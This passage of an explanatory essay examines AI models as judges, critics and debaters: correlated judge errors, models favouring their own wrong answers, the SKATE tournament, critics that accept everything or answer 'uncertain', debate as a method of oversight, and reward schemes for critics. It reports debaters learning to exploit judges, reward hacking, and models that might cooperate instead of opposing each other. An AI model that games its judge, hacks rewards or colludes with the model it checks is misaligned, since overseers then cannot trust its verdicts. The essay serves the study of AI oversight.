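| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as reviewers | 0.31 | 90 | 55% |
| Leading judges from different companies | 0.56 | 130 | 35% |

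Hossain and colleagues found that small open models were right only about 66% of the time as judges, so one may not be the excellent partner that the second row suggests. Suppose a leading judge makes 1,000 decisions and gets 80 wrong. A second leading judge would disagree with about 64 of the decisions and be right in 32 of those cases. The small model would disagree with about 348 and be right in only about 44. It would catch more of the first judge's mistakes than the second leading judge would, but someone would have to sort through about 300 false alarms.

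Some of the measured correlation may come from errors in the answer key, because every judge that correctly answers a mislabeled question will appear to make the same mistake. If two independent judges each err on 5% of two-option questions, and 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, their recorded errors will correlate at 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that wrong labels made little difference for ten open-weight judges, but those judges made so many mistakes that a few bad labels would hardly matter. Wrong labels could also partly explain why stronger models seem to share more errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found two different kinds of AI judge going wrong in the same places, and mentions disagreement among the human raters as one possible cause. Song's planted errors largely avoid the problem, since the location of each one is known.

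### Is a different model better than the same one?

A second AI model is usually an independent opponent. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models checked wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. At those odds, a model that accepts 30% of other models' wrong answers would accept between 50% and 79% of its own. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that, on all seven benchmarks, agreement among different models was a better guide to the correct answer than a check by the model that had produced the candidate answers.

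But using a stronger reviewer may matter more than using a different one. In Song's study, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 57% of the planted errors, compared with 43% for two reviews by Claude. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not significant. Song used a program to match the reviewers' comments to the planted errors and did not check the matches by hand.

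Taking a majority vote of several models can even be less accurate than using the best one alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98% of the questions, including most of those the vote got wrong, but the votes alone were not enough to identify which model was right.

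### Questions that models set for each other

It is easier to know which side of a disagreement to believe when the answer can be checked without asking another model. In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025) had models ask one another what a piece of code would output. Running the code gave the correct answer.

Six models played 50 rounds. In each round, every model tried to write a new question that it could answer and its rivals could not, and then all six answered all the questions. According to the prompt, a model would earn a point for a valid question and a point for each correct answer. Under these rules as written, a model has a reason to write hard questions only if it is trying to finish ahead of its rivals, because it loses no points when they answer correctly.

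Some models wrote harder questions as the game went on. Gould and colleagues then looked only at questions that a model had written and could itself answer more than 55% of the time. Four of the six models did best, relative to their rivals, on their own questions, and a fifth came close. The sixth, Claude Haiku 3.5, had written no questions that it could answer that often.

Selecting the questions produces part of this effect. If two equally good models can each answer half of all questions, and someone keeps only the ones the first can answer, the first will score 100% and the second about 50%. But a model could gain an advantage by selecting its questions in the same way, so a developer shouldn't let one competitor write the whole test. In SKATE every model sets questions, which helps balance their advantages.

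Gould and colleagues also found that questions written by four weaker models could distinguish between two stronger ones, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4. An opponent therefore doesn't need to be as capable as the model it tests, provided there is a reliable way to check the answers. However, if all the models overlook the same kind of problem, none of them will write a question about it.

### Critics that accept everything or decide nothing

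Most scientific claims cannot be checked by running a few lines of code. *Propose, Critique, Falsify*, a 2026 benchmark, tests whether a group of agents that propose, criticize and try to refute claims can lower the false discovery rate, the share of accepted claims that are false. It covers biomedical claims, artificial statistical experiments and judgments of whether an idea is new, and its creators tried it with five models.

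With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, the agents often fell back on a verdict of "uncertain". In many conditions they accepted no claims, so the false discovery rate was undefined (zero divided by zero). With GPT-5.4 they accepted nearly all claims, and the rate was 0.75. A critic that accepts everything has a false discovery rate equal to the share of false claims it was given, so GPT-5.4 probably rejected very few false claims. Telling these models to act as critics was evidently not enough. Having a model repeatedly refine its own work raised the false discovery rate for every model tested.

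"Uncertain" can still be the best verdict. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) points out that an unsupported scientific conclusion can do more harm than no conclusion. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that groups of models that acted as soon as they agreed were wrong in up to 32% of cases, and proposes sending uncertain cases to a person instead. If the verdict on the ZAP70 claim is "uncertain", the critic has been useful if a biologist then tests the claim in cells, but without any follow-up the claim remains as unsettled as before.

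### Arguing before a judge

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more knowledgeable than themselves. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The format is meant to make it hard for the model defending the false answer to hide a flaw that its opponent can point out.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed results from early experiments on debate. In 2022, short debates did not help judges answer questions about a text. In 2023, judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser when the debaters could see a text that the judges could not, and in 2024 debates between stronger models helped weaker models judge in the same situation. When the debaters had no hidden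 information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

Carro and colleagues tested debate on scientific and technological topics that few people know well. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Participants in another group questioned a single adviser who had been assigned the right or the wrong answer, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

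Debate corrected some false beliefs, but random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points, so the judges' final accuracy may have been no better than chance. The group with a single adviser also had fewer mistakes to correct at the start, and with groups this small, chance could easily produce the 9-point difference between the final scores.

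Model judges were less consistent. After reading debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. When copies of similar judges discussed a case together, a minority with the right answer gave in more often than a minority with the wrong one. The pattern reversed in groups of different models, which is some evidence for choosing varied judges.

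A model doesn't argue equally well for whichever side it is assigned. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that, on subjective questions, models were more persuasive when they defended positions they already held. If this also holds for factual questions and both debaters share a false belief, the one assigned to defend the truth will be at a disadvantage. Two copies of one model, as in the 2026 experiment, are especially likely to share beliefs.

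Developers can also use debates to train models, by rewarding whichever answer the judge prefers. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which this training improved accuracy in mathematics, although the debaters learned to exploit the judge. In another study, training with debate reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing what its developer intended. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of four oversight games. Debate worked best for a given difference in ability between the overseer and the supervised model, but all four games worked less often as the supervised model became stronger.

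Unlike an argument, an experiment can produce new evidence. Two models could debate ZAP70 for a hundred rounds, and the judge would still have only the existing evidence and the debaters' accounts of it. If a biologist removes the gene from T cells and measures their IL-2, the result doesn't depend on which model argues better. In principle, automated adversarial collaboration uses new data to decide between the rival theories its agents argue for. *RSI for Science* warns that real experiments are noisy, slow and expensive, unlike a compiler or the rules of a game, and people can still argue about what the result means.

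Debate may therefore be most useful before an experiment, when a second model can point out a missing control for a few cents. It can also be enough to settle a question when the answer follows from material everyone already has, as in a mathematical proof, because the judge can check the disputed step.

### What to reward an opponent for

If a developer trains a model to find flaws by rewarding each objection, the model's best strategy is to object to everything. Reviewers make many false objections even without this incentive. In Song's experiment, at least 65% of the average reviewer's comments did not match a planted error. Some may have identified real mistakes that nobody had planted, but others clearly arose because the reviewer lacked knowledge, such as complaints that a tool did not exist when it did. Song also cites his earlier preprint, which has not been peer reviewed. In that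 study, a second round of review by the same model raised false positives by 62% without finding more of the errors.

Rewarding only confirmed refutations is better, but a model that loses nothing when it is wrong should still submit every objection it can think of. Suppose it gains R points for a confirmed refutation and loses c points for a rejected one. An objection is then worth making only if the chance that it is right exceeds

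c ÷ (R + c)

If R and c are both 1, the model should object when it is more than 50% sure there is a flaw. If missing a flaw would do serious harm, as in a drug trial, the developer could raise R to 9, which would lower the threshold to 10%.

The developer also needs an outside check to confirm the refutation, such as running a program, looking up a document or doing an experiment. The model that made the claim has an incentive to reject the refutation, and a third model may share the critic's mistake or learn to reward objections that only sound convincing. Programming suits outside checks well because one input that produces the wrong output is enough to refute a program, and anyone can repeat the test. Sinha, Goel and colleagues argue in *Can Language Models Falsify?* that benchmarks have concentrated on whether models can produce solutions, and that more of them should test whether models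 can refute one.

Checking one objection about biology could take weeks. The developer could check a random tenth of the objections and multiply the gains and losses by ten. The model's expected reward would stay the same as long as it couldn't predict which objections would be checked.

A critic that raises no objections is harder to assess, because the claim may be sound or the critic may have missed the flaw. Models might also cooperate instead of opposing each other. The developer can measure how often the critic misses flaws by planting known ones among the real claims. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of containing a serious flaw, and the critic finds nothing. If the critic found 80 of 100 planted flaws, that chance falls to 17%, but if it found only 30, it falls only to 41%.

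Testing a critic with planted flaws works only if the flaws are about as hard to find as real ones and the critic can't recognize them as planted. It also matters who plants them. According to Song's records, Claude Opus 4.6 planted the errors in his experiment and was also one of the reviewers, so the test may have left out the kinds of mistake that Claude would never think of.
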